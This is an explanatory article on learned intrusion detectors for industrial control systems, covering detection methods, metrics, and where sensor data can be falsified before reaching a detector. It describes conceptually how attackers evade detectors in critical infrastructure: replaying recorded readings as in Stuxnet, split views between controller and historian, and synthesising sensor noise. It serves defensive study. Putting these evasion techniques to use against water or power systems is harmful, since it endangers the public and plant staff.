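# Trust in the sensor and network data that learned intrusion detectors analyse in cyber-physical systems

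## What does a learned intrusion detector in a plant or grid read, and how does it decide?

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as water treatment or power supply, that networked computers run through sensors and actuators. Sensors measure the process, controllers work out a response, and actuators such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers carry it out. In industry, the controllers, networks and operator stations that run a process make up an industrial control system (ICS). Attacks on these systems have done physical harm. A former employee spilled a large quantity of sewage into an Australian park, and an attack on an Iranian enrichment plant made centrifuges fail (Umer and Jilani, 2022, *Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems*).

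An intrusion detector is a program that monitors plant data and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A learned intrusion detector determines what counts as wrong through machine learning on past data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Most of the research has examined how well such detectors compute, rather than whether the data they receive deserve trust.

### From the tank to the detector

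Take a water tank with a base of 2 square metres. Water flows in at 1.2 cubic metres an hour and out at 0.8. The surplus of 0.4 cubic metres spreads over 2 square metres, so the level rises 0.2 metres an hour: 1.00 m at ten o'clock, 1.20 m at eleven. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, write the same balance for a real tank as

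Area × dh/dt = Q_in − Q_out

where h is the level and the two Qs are the flows.

A level sensor turns the height of the water into a signal and sends it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer beside the process. The PLC repeatedly runs a short program that reads the latest sensor values, computes commands and sends them to the valve and the pump. A supervisory system, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects values from many PLCs. In an example layout in NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. Operators see the collected values on their screens, and a database called the historian stores them.

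The detector usually receives data last. Erba (2023), in *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, places it above the PLCs and the local supervisory stations, at the level where a plant gathers data from its separate areas. Several machines receive the figure 1.20 and pass it on before it reaches the detector, and an attacker who controls one of them can change it.

Detectors fall into two groups according to what they read. A process-based detector reads sensor values and actuator states, such as a level of 1.20 m, an inflow of 1.2, an outflow of 0.8 and an open inlet valve. A network-based detector reads the packets that carry such values, or statistics computed from those packets, such as which machine sent a message to which, how long the message was, and how many seconds had passed since the last one. Umer and Jilani note that most detectors for industrial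 systems work on traffic, because the field took its methods from intrusion detection on the internet, and that few use both kinds of data.

The families overlap because packets contain readings. Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 gigabytes of traffic at a working US water facility. About 95% of the transmissions used Modbus, a common industrial protocol, and from these the researchers rebuilt the history of each value held in the PLCs. Of these signals, 91.5% never changed, 5.3% jumped between a few discrete values, and 3.2% varied continuously, as a tank level does.

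### Reconstruction

One common type of process-based detector uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input in a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on records of normal operation until its output closely matches its input. Because the narrow layer can't hold all the information in the input, the network learns to reconstruct accurately only the combinations of values that recur in normal data. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations less accurately, and the detector uses the size of the error as its alarm signal.

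Suppose the detector for the tank takes in four numbers: the level at ten, the level at eleven, the inflow and the outflow. Normal data look like (1.00, 1.20, 1.2, 0.8). Now the tank springs a leak and the detector receives (1.00, 1.10, 1.2, 0.8). The network, fitted to tanks that do not leak, outputs perhaps (0.98, 1.17, 1.18, 0.81). The differences are 0.02, −0.07, 0.02 and −0.01. Squaring and averaging them gives the mean squared error, here 0.00145. (Real detectors first rescale all signals to a common range, so that metres and cubic metres can share an average.)

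In the last step, the detector compares that error with a threshold. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), which covers engine faults rather than attacks, sets the threshold at the mean error on healthy training data plus a multiple of the standard deviation of those errors, for example 2.5. If the tank detector's training errors average 0.0004 with a standard deviation of 0.0002, the threshold is 0.0009 and the leak sets off the alarm. A larger multiple gives fewer false alarms but more misses.

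Averaging makes a single sensor's error harder to detect in large plants. The level error of 0.07, once squared, adds about 0.0012 to a mean over four numbers but only 0.0001 to a mean over 51, the number of sensors and actuators that the most widely used water testbed records.

### Forecasting

A predictive detector forecasts the next reading rather than reconstructing the current one. From the level at ten o'clock and the two flows, the model forecasts a level of 1.20 m at eleven. The reported level at eleven is 1.10 m, so the residual, the difference between the two, is 0.10 m. The detector raises an alarm when the residual is large.

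*Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2018) describes a detector for a whole treatment plant whose historian logged every signal once a second. A neural network forecasts all the signals at once. For each signal, the detector takes the absolute residual, subtracts that signal's average residual and divides by its standard deviation. If the residuals on a tank's level sensor average 0.01 m with a standard deviation of 0.02 m, a residual of 0.10 m scores (0.10 − 0.01) / 0.02 = 4.5. This scaling tolerates larger errors from an erratic sensor than from a steady one. The detector then uses only the highest score among all the signals, so that averaging doesn't hide one badly wrong sensor. It raises an alarm only if this score stays above the threshold for a minimum time, because pumps switch on and off abruptly and each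 switch can produce a brief large residual without an attack.

A detector that forecasts judges each reading in light of earlier ones. A level of 1.10 m is normal for the tank, but it is wrong at eleven o'clock after 1.00 m at ten, given those flows. *LSTM for Model-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) demonstrates this on a simple water tank. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next. The paper's LSTM received only the state of a valve, open or closed, and had to predict the outflow. Its memory came to track the water level, which was not in the training data. The first anomalous outflow readings were within the normal range, so a detector that judged each instant separately could not have caught them.

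Some predictive detectors output a probability distribution instead of a single forecast. In *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017) had their network output a distribution for the next log entry, and flagged entries to which it gave a low probability. They did this because the residuals of a healthy plant grow and shrink with the plant's state, so one fixed threshold fits poorly.

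### Adding up small residuals

A slower leak might let the level rise 0.17 m an hour instead of 0.20. The residual is then 0.03 m every hour, and a detector with a threshold of 0.05 m stays silent until the tank is in trouble. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, addresses this case. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each new residual r:

S_new = max(0, S_old + |r| − b)

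The constant b allows for noise. Engineers set it a little above the average residual in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back to zero during it. When S exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and resets S to zero. With b = 0.01 m and a threshold of 0.10 m, the slow leak adds 0.02 m to S each hour, so S reaches 0.10 m after five hours and exceeds the threshold in the sixth.

*Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), on water distribution networks, describes two ways to handle several sensors. One merges all the residuals into a single number. The other keeps a separate total for each sensor, which can reveal a problem confined to one location.

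How much CUSUM helps depends on the attack. In one experiment by Urbina and colleagues, a chemical dosing pump stayed on despite "off" commands while reporting that it was off. A test that accumulated residuals detected this, but a test on single residuals did not. Kravchik and Shabtai tried CUSUM but dropped it because their own rule did better and needed only two settings in all, whereas CUSUM needed two for every signal. However, they tested on a fixed set of recorded attacks. Urbina and colleagues were considering an attacker who deliberately keeps each residual small, the kind of attack CUSUM is designed to detect.

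### Windows of traffic

A network-based detector usually classifies windows of traffic, say one minute long, rather than single packets. For each window, it computes a list of numbers called features. Those in Umer and Jilani's survey include bits per packet, connections per second, the interval between messages, fields from packet headers, and counts of short byte sequences in the packet contents. A classifier then uses the list to label the window "normal" or "attack".

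If the supervisory system polls the tank's PLC every 5 seconds, a normal minute contains 12 requests and 12 replies, with a mean gap of 5 seconds between requests and, in this example, no commands that change a setting. A minute with 15 requests, three of them commands from an unfamiliar machine, gives a different list. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) point out in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* that control networks have a fixed topology, regular communication patterns and few protocols, which may make intrusions easier to detect there than on a company network.

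Supervised training of a classifier needs correctly labelled examples of both normal and attack data. Labelled attacks are scarce, and no collection of them can include a kind of attack that nobody has seen yet. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024) defines semi-supervised training as needing only normal data. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Kravchik and Shabtai, as well as Inoue and colleagues, trained on normal records but called the result "unsupervised".

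*Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) also applies autoencoders to network traffic, in this case GOOSE messages, the short broadcasts that protection devices in an electrical substation use to announce events such as a tripped breaker. Each message carries a state number, which goes up when something changes, and a sequence number, which goes up with every repeat. Replayed or impersonated messages disturb the order of these numbers, and models that follow the order over time separated such attacks from normal traffic most clearly. Both autoencoders in the study had an area under the ROC curve above 0.87, which means that a random attack sample got a higher error than a random normal one more than 87% of the time. Guessing would score 50%.

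### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the tank detector produces one classification a minute for 10,000 minutes, about a week, and an attack is under way during 100 of those minutes.

| | Attack minutes | Normal minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,801 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of attack samples that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are attacks, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. Most of the detector's alarms are therefore false, despite its 1% false-positive rate, because normal samples are so much more common than attack samples. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 98.8% here, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

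Urbina and colleagues therefore prefer to report the expected time between false alarms. For the tank, this is 100 minutes of normal operation, and an operator can judge whether the staff on shift could handle false alarms that often.

Published scores also need some care because studies count different things. Inoue and colleagues counted log entries, while Kravchik and Shabtai counted attacks, and treated an attack as detected if an alarm overlapped it or a set period just after it. They argued that a plant behaves abnormally for some time after an attack ends, so counting entries would penalise a detector for correct alarms during the recovery. That is a fair point, but it means that a recall of 80% of attacks is not equivalent to a recall of 80% of entries.

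The other reason is the threshold. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026), an industrial case study, chose its thresholds afterwards, using labelled data, to show the best performance each model could reach. It states that these thresholds are not settings for deployment. The GOOSE study likewise advises operators to recalibrate on their own normal traffic first.

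### Why learn at all, and what the method takes for granted

Learning is hardly necessary for the tank, because the balance equation predicts the level so well that Urbina and colleagues saw no need to test another model. In the same testbed, they also studied acid dosing to control the water's pH. For pH, which responds late and nonlinearly, they had to fit models to recorded data. Most processes in a real plant are more like the pH control than the tank. Inoue and colleagues call building accurate models of such systems "notoriously difficult", but a learned detector needs only the logs that the historian already keeps.

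Documents can also be wrong about the plant. Umer and Jilani cite a treatment plant where the vendor's specification and the PLC program both gave a tank's upper limit as 1,100 litres, but the recorded data showed it was 900 in practice. Equipment also changes with age, and a model fitted to recent data can reflect those changes, unlike a manual.

A learned detector depends on good data both in training and in operation. Kravchik and Shabtai state that training assumes the data represent normal behaviour completely and contain no attacks, and they add that both assumptions deserve scrutiny. Cárdenas and colleagues based their case for process-based detection on the idea that attackers can hide how they broke in but not their effect on the physical process. That holds as long as the effect shows in the data the detector receives.

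A residual is the difference between the expected value and the *reported* value. Suppose the tank's inlet really delivers 1.4 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises 0.3 m an hour and reaches 1.30 m at eleven. The detector's calculations use only the reported values, not the true level. If it still receives an inflow of 1.2, an outflow of 0.8 and a level of 1.20 m, the forecast matches the reported level, the autoencoder reproduces its input closely, and the CUSUM total stays at zero.

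## Where between the process and the detector can data be altered?

In the last example, the tank's real level was 1.30 m but the detector received 1.20 m. An intruder could have introduced the false figure at any of seven places: the physical quantity at the sensor, the wiring or bus between the sensor and a processor, the controller, the field network, the supervisory network, the historian, or the detector's own machine. The place determines who else receives the false figure. It also determines where evidence first appears, because a change made between two points makes the data at those points differ. A vantage point is a place on this path where a defender can observe the data.

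### The sensor and its wiring

An attacker can deceive a sensor without touching any data, for example by heating a temperature probe or holding down the float of a level gauge. *SentryBus* (More, Batista and colleagues, 2026) cites published attacks of this kind, including the use of sound to disturb drones' gyroscopes. Everything from the controller onward then receives the same false reading, so all the digital records agree. The first evidence is physical, such as a different reading on a second gauge, a worker's check with a measuring stick, or an overflowing tank.

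Data can next be altered on the link from the sensor to a processor. In many small devices this is an I²C bus, a pair of wires that carries digital messages between chips. SentryBus, published in August 2026, is a monitor for such a bus and a test bench for finding where manipulation leaves traces. An ordinary I²C sensor sends data only when the processor requests it, so it can't delay or replay its own readings. An attacker can delay or replay them by inserting a device between the sensor and the processor. The device collects readings from the sensor and answers the processor's requests.

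More and colleagues define four observation points: the bus on the sensor's side of the inserted device, the bus on the processor's side, the processor's memory, and the telemetry that the processor sends onward. The first evidence depends on the attack:

- If the inserted device changes a reading, evidence can appear on the processor's side of the bus.
- If it changes a command on the way to the sensor, such as a new sampling rate, only the sensor's side carries the wrong command.
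- If malicious software changes the value in the processor's memory, the bus shows nothing.
- If someone swaps the sensor for a faithful imitation, there may be no evidence at any of the four points.

The SentryBus monitor reads only the processor's side, because that is where a monitor could be placed in practice. The researchers therefore measured how visible an inserted device is from there. Their processor read an optical pulse sensor 50 times a second. They timed 497 readings without the device and 497 with the device passing values on unaltered. The median time for one reading rose by 0.842%, from 935.4 to 943.3 microseconds. The interval between readings stayed at 20.001 milliseconds, and the average values on the two sides of the device agreed to within one count.

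A monitor that checked only the schedule and the content would have missed the device. The device did increase the standard deviation of the reading time from 0.05 to 1.96 microseconds, but that increase would show only that something was in the line, not that it was changing values.

These measurements show how well such a device can hide, not how well SentryBus detects attacks. More and colleagues have not yet run controlled attack trials and explicitly claim no detection rate. Their sensor was a wearable-health module on a laboratory bench, so the microsecond figures may not apply to a level sensor in a plant. The monitor also flagged all 16 windows of a harmless recording when the researchers scored it against a baseline from another session. The cause was a difference in lighting at the sensor, not the inserted device.

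### The controller

An intruder who reprograms a controller can change the values it reports, the commands it sends, or both. Operators, the historian and the detector all depend on the controller's reports. The true signal still arrives at the controller's input terminals, so the first evidence is a mismatch between that signal and the reported value. An engineer can also find the alteration by comparing the controller's program with a trusted copy.

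Stuxnet, the malicious software behind the centrifuge failures in Iran, falsified readings inside the controller. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyses a version that attacked the controllers of the centrifuges' protection system. Its code sat between the controller's electrical inputs and outputs and the legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop for as long as the attack ran. The legitimate program kept running on the recorded values, which also reached the control room's screens and any alarm software there, so the process appeared normal. An instrument on the input wiring would have shown the true signals.

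The deception worked well. Langner (2013) concluded that nobody would ever have discovered this version if a later, less sophisticated one had not drawn public attention.

### The networks, the historian and the detector's machine

The field network carries values between controllers. Suppose one PLC measures the level in a tank and a second PLC runs the pump that empties it. An intruder on the network between them changes the reported level from 1.30 m to 1.20 m, so the second PLC pumps too little. The historian polls the first PLC and still records 1.30 m. A detector that reads the historian therefore gets the true level, while the second PLC gets the false one. The first evidence of the attack is that the two PLCs hold different values for the same tank.

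A defender who has only the historian's records can't see that mismatch. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined SWaT, a six-stage water treatment testbed. More than 95% of the messages carrying process values travelled at the control level and never appeared in the supervisory records.

The supervisory network carries the PLCs' replies to the SCADA server, the operators' screens and the historian. An intruder who changes the replies there can mislead all three, along with any detector that depends on them, while the PLC keeps the true value and acts on it. The first evidence of tampering is the difference between the value in the PLC and the value on record. A detector that reads a copy of the network traffic may receive either value, depending on whether the traffic is copied before or after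 the intruder changes it.

An intruder in the historian can rewrite old records as well as new ones. Screens that take live values from the PLCs stay correct, but a detector that reads the historian receives the false values. If engineers later retrain the detector on those records, it also learns from false data. The changes show up when someone compares the records with live values, captured traffic or an untouched backup.

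An intruder on the detector's own machine can change the incoming values, raise the alarm threshold or suppress the alarm. These changes do not reach any other device, so every other record in the plant remains accurate. To find them, someone has to compare the detector's inputs and settings with a copy kept on another machine.

A monitoring machine can also lose data without any intruder. More and colleagues found that their low-cost recording instrument sometimes cut every recording short, after about 0.5 seconds with one set of software and 1.8 seconds with another. The system logs showed no error. The researchers caught the loss by comparing the number of samples delivered with the sampling rate multiplied by the requested duration. Theirs was a laboratory instrument, but any detector that receives data through a capture device could lose some of it the same way.

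### The split view

A split view occurs when the controller and the detector receive different values for the same sensor. The table shows when this happens in the tank example, where the true level is 1.30 m, an intruder substitutes 1.20 m at one place, and the detector reads from the historian.

| Where the false value enters | PLC's program uses | Operator's live screen | Historian | Detector |
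|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or its wiring | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Controller's outgoing reports | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Supervisory network, on the link to the historian | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Historian | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Detector's machine | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

A false value on the field side (first row) reaches both the controller and the detector. It can cause physical harm by itself, because the PLC may keep filling a tank that is already too full. Comparing the plant's digital records with one another does not reveal the false value, since the controller and the detector received the same data.

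In the other rows, the PLC still acts on the true level, so the false value alone doesn't disturb the process. An attacker would use it to hide harm done by other means, such as an altered pump command. But the true and false values conflict, which a defender could detect. Stuxnet avoided this conflict by sending the same recorded values to both the legitimate control program and the control room.

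An attacker can also send one false value to the controller and a different, normal-looking one to the historian. Sheng and colleagues studied this case in August 2026. They wanted to use a passive copy of the network traffic to give detectors the values that the historian never stores. Extracting these values is difficult because a message may contain many in a row with no labels. For example, a 129-byte message can be divided into fields in about 10³⁸ ways.

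Their method first looks for regular polling, since messages that repeat on a fixed cycle are likely to carry process values. It then searches for a plausible way to divide the whole message into fields, rather than fixing one field boundary at a time. Finally, it matches the resulting series with the historian's records to determine which field is the tank level and which is a flow. On SWaT, it recovered 35 of the 36 historian signals that varied. In traffic between one PLC and its neighbours, it also found 12 of the 13 values that two experts had identified, and the one it missed never changed during the recording.

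The researchers then built two split-view scenarios. In one, a false level reading leads the controller to let a tank run too low. In the other, false valve and pump states lead to an overflow. In both, the historian shows normal-looking values for the attacked signals. The researchers gave two existing process-based detectors, PASAD and GeCo, three kinds of input: the historian's records alone, those records plus the recovered values, and both with an added comparison that counted an uncertain alarm only if the historian and the network traffic disagreed. The scores are F1, which combines recall and precision into one number from 0 to 1.

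| Detector and falsified signal | Historian only | With recovered values | With comparison added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, tank level | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PASAD, valve and pump | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| GeCo, tank level | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| GeCo, valve and pump | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

When the tank level was falsified, PASAD took an average of 187 seconds to raise its first valid alarm using the historian's records, but only 4 seconds using the recovered values. The detector was the same in both cases, so the gain came from observing the data at a different point.

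The scores in the first column are probably high because Sheng and colleagues made only the attacked signals look normal in the historian, so the effects on neighbouring flows and equipment could still show there. An attacker who also falsified the neighbouring signals would leave less for a historian-based detector to find. No available SWaT release had traffic and historian records aligned in time during attacks, so they inserted attack values into recordings of normal operation, 20 times for each scenario.

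A comparison of network traffic with historian records also has to tolerate harmless differences. The historian samples less often than the controllers transmit, so the two don't always match even when the plant is running normally. Requiring every historian record of a signal to match the traffic, instead of 95% of them, reduced the number of SWaT signals that passed from 35 to 24. The method also needs unencrypted messages with a stable layout. It can't detect a false value that enters at the sensor, because the traffic and the historian then contain the same false value.

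### Falsified displays at water utilities

Attackers have falsified readings at working utilities too. MITRE's *Unitronics Defacement Campaign* (2024) records intrusions in November 2023 in which CyberAv3ngers, a group US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, defaced the screens attached to controllers. By 2026 the group's methods were less visible. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. The targets were water, wastewater and energy organisations in the US and the UK with control equipment exposed to the internet. According to IntelFusions' summary of the research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group could alter control logic and the values on operators' screens.

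A joint advisory from US agencies, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), reports that intruders altered the data on operator and SCADA displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning to operators. At one victim, the intruders loaded a controller program that kept the logic for downstream functions but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

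The two reports are not fully independent, since Unit 42 relied on US government reporting for its account of the rewritten safety logic. The advisory attributes the 2026 attacks to "Iranian-affiliated" actors and names CyberAv3ngers only in connection with earlier, similar activity, while Unit 42 attributes the campaign to that group. The physical consequences may have been limited. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) notes that Unit 42 does not say any water became unsafe.

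These incidents show that attackers have deceived operators, but not that they have deceived a learned detector. The advisory mentions no such detector at any victim, and it does not specify where the false display values entered. If the altered controllers reported them, a detector that relied on those reports would have received them too. But if the intruders changed only the display, the controllers' messages could have remained accurate, and a detector reading them could still have identified the problem. Disabling a controller's alarm logic would not by itself have stopped a separate detector from working.

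In Langner's account of Stuxnet, a 21-second loop of recorded values reached both the screens and the alarm software. A learned detector that took its data from the control room would therefore have analysed the same loop, but Langner describes only the deception of human operators and conventional alarms.

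## How does detecting an attack differ from verifying the data analysed?

Detecting an attack means deciding whether the data look like data from an attack. Verifying the data means establishing that they come from the stated source, are unaltered, current and complete, and, where possible, match the physical world. A detector can detect attacks well without verifying its data. For example, a detector that received the recorded readings Stuxnet replayed could have calculated every residual correctly and still raised no alarm.

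### Five properties of a reading

Suppose the detector receives the entry "tank level, eleven o'clock, 1.20 m". Anyone who relies on that entry assumes that it has five properties, and each can fail while the other four hold:

- **Authenticity:** the data come from the stated source. This fails if an intruder's laptop sends 1.20 m in the sensor's name, even if the level happens to be 1.20 m.
- **Integrity:** nobody altered the data. This fails if the sensor sends 1.203 m and an intruder changes it to 1.201 m, even though both figures are within the sensor's margin of error.
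- **Freshness:** the data are current. This fails if the eleven o'clock reading arrives again at noon in place of the noon reading, even if inflow and outflow were equal for the whole hour and the level hasn't moved.
- **Completeness:** nothing is missing. This fails if the readings from 11:10 to 11:20 never arrive, even if all the others are genuine and correct. The level could have risen and fallen again in between.
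- **Veracity:** the reading matches the physical quantity. This fails if someone holds down the float of the level gauge, so that the sensor promptly reports 1.20 m over an untouched network while the water stands at 1.30 m.

Authenticity, integrity, freshness and completeness concern the message and its transmission, so a defender can establish them by digital means such as signatures and sequence numbers. Veracity is whether a reading matches the physical state it reports, such as the level in a tank. Gollmann (2012), in *Veracity, Plausibility, and Reputation*, proposed it as a separate security property because, even on a well-protected network, "false data will be delivered securely".

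Krotofil (2023), in *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, defines veracity as the property that "an assertion truthfully reflects the aspect it makes a statement about". This definition doesn't depend on intent, so a badly calibrated gauge violates veracity as much as an intruder does, and a controller that relies on the reading acts wrongly in either case. The choice of defence does depend on intent, because if one of three gauges fails by accident, the other two can outvote it, but an intruder may be able to falsify all three.

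*Data veracity in intelligent transportation systems* uses a broad meaning of veracity that includes timeliness, precision and completeness. The narrower meaning is more useful in a plant, where a reading can be timely, precise and complete and still be wrong. Research on data quality uses similar words for a different purpose. Chen, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-Based Cyber Intrusion Detection*, assessed how well 11 datasets suited the training of intrusion detectors. A dataset could do well in such an assessment even if an intruder had written part of it.

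### True or false data, safe or attacked process

Varying the data and the process independently shows how the two tasks differ. In the tank example, the level is 1.00 m at ten o'clock and the flows are normal, so the detector forecasts 1.20 m at eleven. It raises an alarm if the reported level differs from the forecast by more than 0.05 m. In the attack, an intruder opens a drain that has no flow meter, and the level reaches only 1.10 m. The verifier in the table is an ideal one, such as an engineer who checks every reported level with a measuring stick.

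| Process | Data | True level | Reported level | Detector reports | Verifier reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | True | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | No alarm | Data true |
| Attacked | True | 1.10 m | 1.10 m | Alarm | Data true |
| Safe | False | 1.20 m | 1.10 m | Alarm | Data false |
| Attacked | False | 1.10 m | 1.20 m | No alarm | Data false |

The detector raises no alarm at a reported tank level of 1.20 m, even if an intruder is draining the tank and falsifying the level. It raises an alarm at a reported 1.10 m, even if someone has fabricated the drop. The verifier can detect both falsifications because it checks whether the reported level matches the true one. But if an intruder drains the tank to 1.10 m and the reported level is also 1.10 m, the verifier confirms that the data are true without identifying the attack.

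The operator of a water tank needs to know both whether the detector has raised an alarm and whether the data it analysed are true. An alarm on true data calls for action at the tank, but if the data are false, the operator should inspect the tank before touching a valve, because adding water to make up for a leak that doesn't exist could cause an overflow. If the data are false and there is no alarm, the state of the tank is unknown.

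### A limit on every detector

In the table, a concealed attack and normal operation give the detector identical inputs. More often, an attack changes the inputs slightly, and the size of that change limits how well any detector can perform, regardless of its design or the amount of training data.

Let P(x) be the probability that the detector receives the input x in normal operation, and Q(x) the probability that it receives x under attack. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

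TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. For any detector,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

A small example shows why. Suppose the detector receives a single level reading, which can take only three values.

| Reported level | Probability in normal operation | Probability under attack | Difference |
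|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 m | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| 1.20 m | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 1.30 m | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30 + 0) = 0.30. A detector is a rule for which inputs to flag. If it flags only 1.10 m, its recall is 40% and its false-positive rate is 10%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If it also flags 1.20 m, both rates are 90% and the gap is zero.

Each flagged input adds its difference, shown in the last column, to the gap between recall and false-positive rate. The gap is therefore largest when the detector flags every input with a positive difference and none with a negative one. Each column of probabilities adds up to 1, so the differences sum to zero, and the positive ones add up to half the total absolute difference. This half is the total variation distance, and it is the largest possible gap. A detector that flags an input only some of the time adds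 only part of that input's difference, so flagging at random can't exceed this limit either.

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, state the same limit in terms of errors. For any detector, the probabilities of a missed attack and a false alarm add up to at least 1 − TV(P, Q). The paper calls an attack strictly stealthy if no detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate, and ε-stealthy if no detector's recall can exceed that rate by more than ε. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses the same definitions. Khazraei and colleagues also derive conditions under which an attacker who knows a plant's dynamics can drive the plant into an unsafe state while keeping ε small.

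The limit is loose at low false-positive rates. In the example, it would allow a recall of 31% at a false-positive rate of 1%. But to keep false positives that low, the detector could flag only one in ten of the 1.10 m readings, and its recall would be 4%. A learned detector may also fall well short of the limit because it has to estimate P from past records and usually knows little about Q, which the attacker chooses.

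However, small differences add up over time. If the readings in the example were independent, a detector could collect ten of them and raise an alarm when three or more were 1.10 m. Its recall would be 83% and its false-positive rate 7%. The limit still holds, because the input is now a series of ten readings, and the two distributions of such series are further apart. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) analyses this effect over ever longer records. Its definition of stealth lets the difference between the distributions grow in proportion to time, so an attack that meets it may eventually become detectable. Khazraei and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which ε must hold for the whole attack.

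Better processing can't reveal an attack if the inputs have the same distribution as in normal operation, because every feature or score that a program computes from them will also have the same distribution. The distance between the attack and normal distributions is then 0, and recall can't exceed the false-positive rate. For example, a detector that flags 1% of normal minutes also flags 1% of attack minutes. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) compares such a detector to a random guess, since the chance of an alarm is the same whether or not an attack is under way.

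### Replay and the choice of inputs

Replay, in which an attacker sends data recorded during normal operation in place of current data, seems to create this situation. If the attacker picks the recording at random from the plant's normal history, and the detector examines only the readings in one window, the inputs have the same distribution as in normal operation. Only the switch to the recording might be visible, as a jump in the values.

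This limit applies only to a given set of inputs, however, and a defender can add inputs. Suppose the tank stands at 1.30 m every night and 1.10 m every day, and the attacker replays all data twelve hours late. The reported level is still 1.30 m half the time and 1.10 m the other half, so a detector given only the level cannot distinguish the replay from normal operation. A detector that also has a clock can, because the level is normally high at night and low by day, and the replay reverses this. The total variation distance between normal and replayed inputs rises from 0 to 1, and a simple rule can catch every replayed reading without false positives.

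Khazraei and colleagues cite the general principle that adding a variable can increase but never reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure of how much two distributions differ. The new variable helps only if the attacker's data fail to match it. Adding the time of day, for example, would not expose a replay of data recorded at the same time yesterday.

Comparing sensor readings with the archive could reveal a replay attack, because real readings contain noise and a long series hardly ever repeats exactly. Suppose the last digit of the level reading is effectively random. The chance that 20 readings in a row match one particular stretch of the archive is then at most 1 in 10²⁰. A year of readings taken once a second contains about 31.5 million such stretches, so the chance of an accidental match with any of them is below one in a trillion, which makes an exact match strong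 evidence of replay.

The comparison does not work for a signal that stays constant, such as that of a valve that has been open all year, because every day's record is the same. Most of the signals that Urbina and colleagues recorded were just as constant. An attacker can also defeat the comparison by adding fresh noise to the recording. Krotofil describes an algorithm that learns the pattern of a sensor's noise and generates more like it. Its code and data fit into about 400 bytes.

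Both the clock and the archive expose replay by showing that the data are not current. They are therefore checks of freshness, even if a detector runs them. *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking* (2018) proposes that the control system add a secret random signal, called a watermark, to its commands. The detector then tests the residuals together with that signal. An old recording lacks the response that a live process would show to the current watermark.

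### Signed but false

Verifying where data came from also has a limit, because authentic, unaltered data can still be wrong. Suppose a thermometer in a tank of water at 20 °C signs every reading with a secret key. If someone warms the probe to 35 °C, the thermometer reports and signs 35 °C. The signature is valid because the thermometer produced that reading and nobody has changed it since, but the reading is 15 degrees above the water's temperature.

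Krotofil also points out that signatures do not help if a reading was wrong before it entered the communication system, and she collects published examples. In one, researchers aimed electromagnetic interference at temperature sensors. The sensors' amplifiers turned the interference into a steady voltage, which shifted the reading to a wrong value within the normal range. The researchers say an attacker in an adjacent room could use this effect to make an infant incubator heat or cool to unsafe temperatures.

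In another example, devices connected to the same line converted one analogue signal into different digital values. The motor received "on", while the safety controller displayed "off". This split view arose without anyone altering a digital message, and each device could have signed the value it actually registered.

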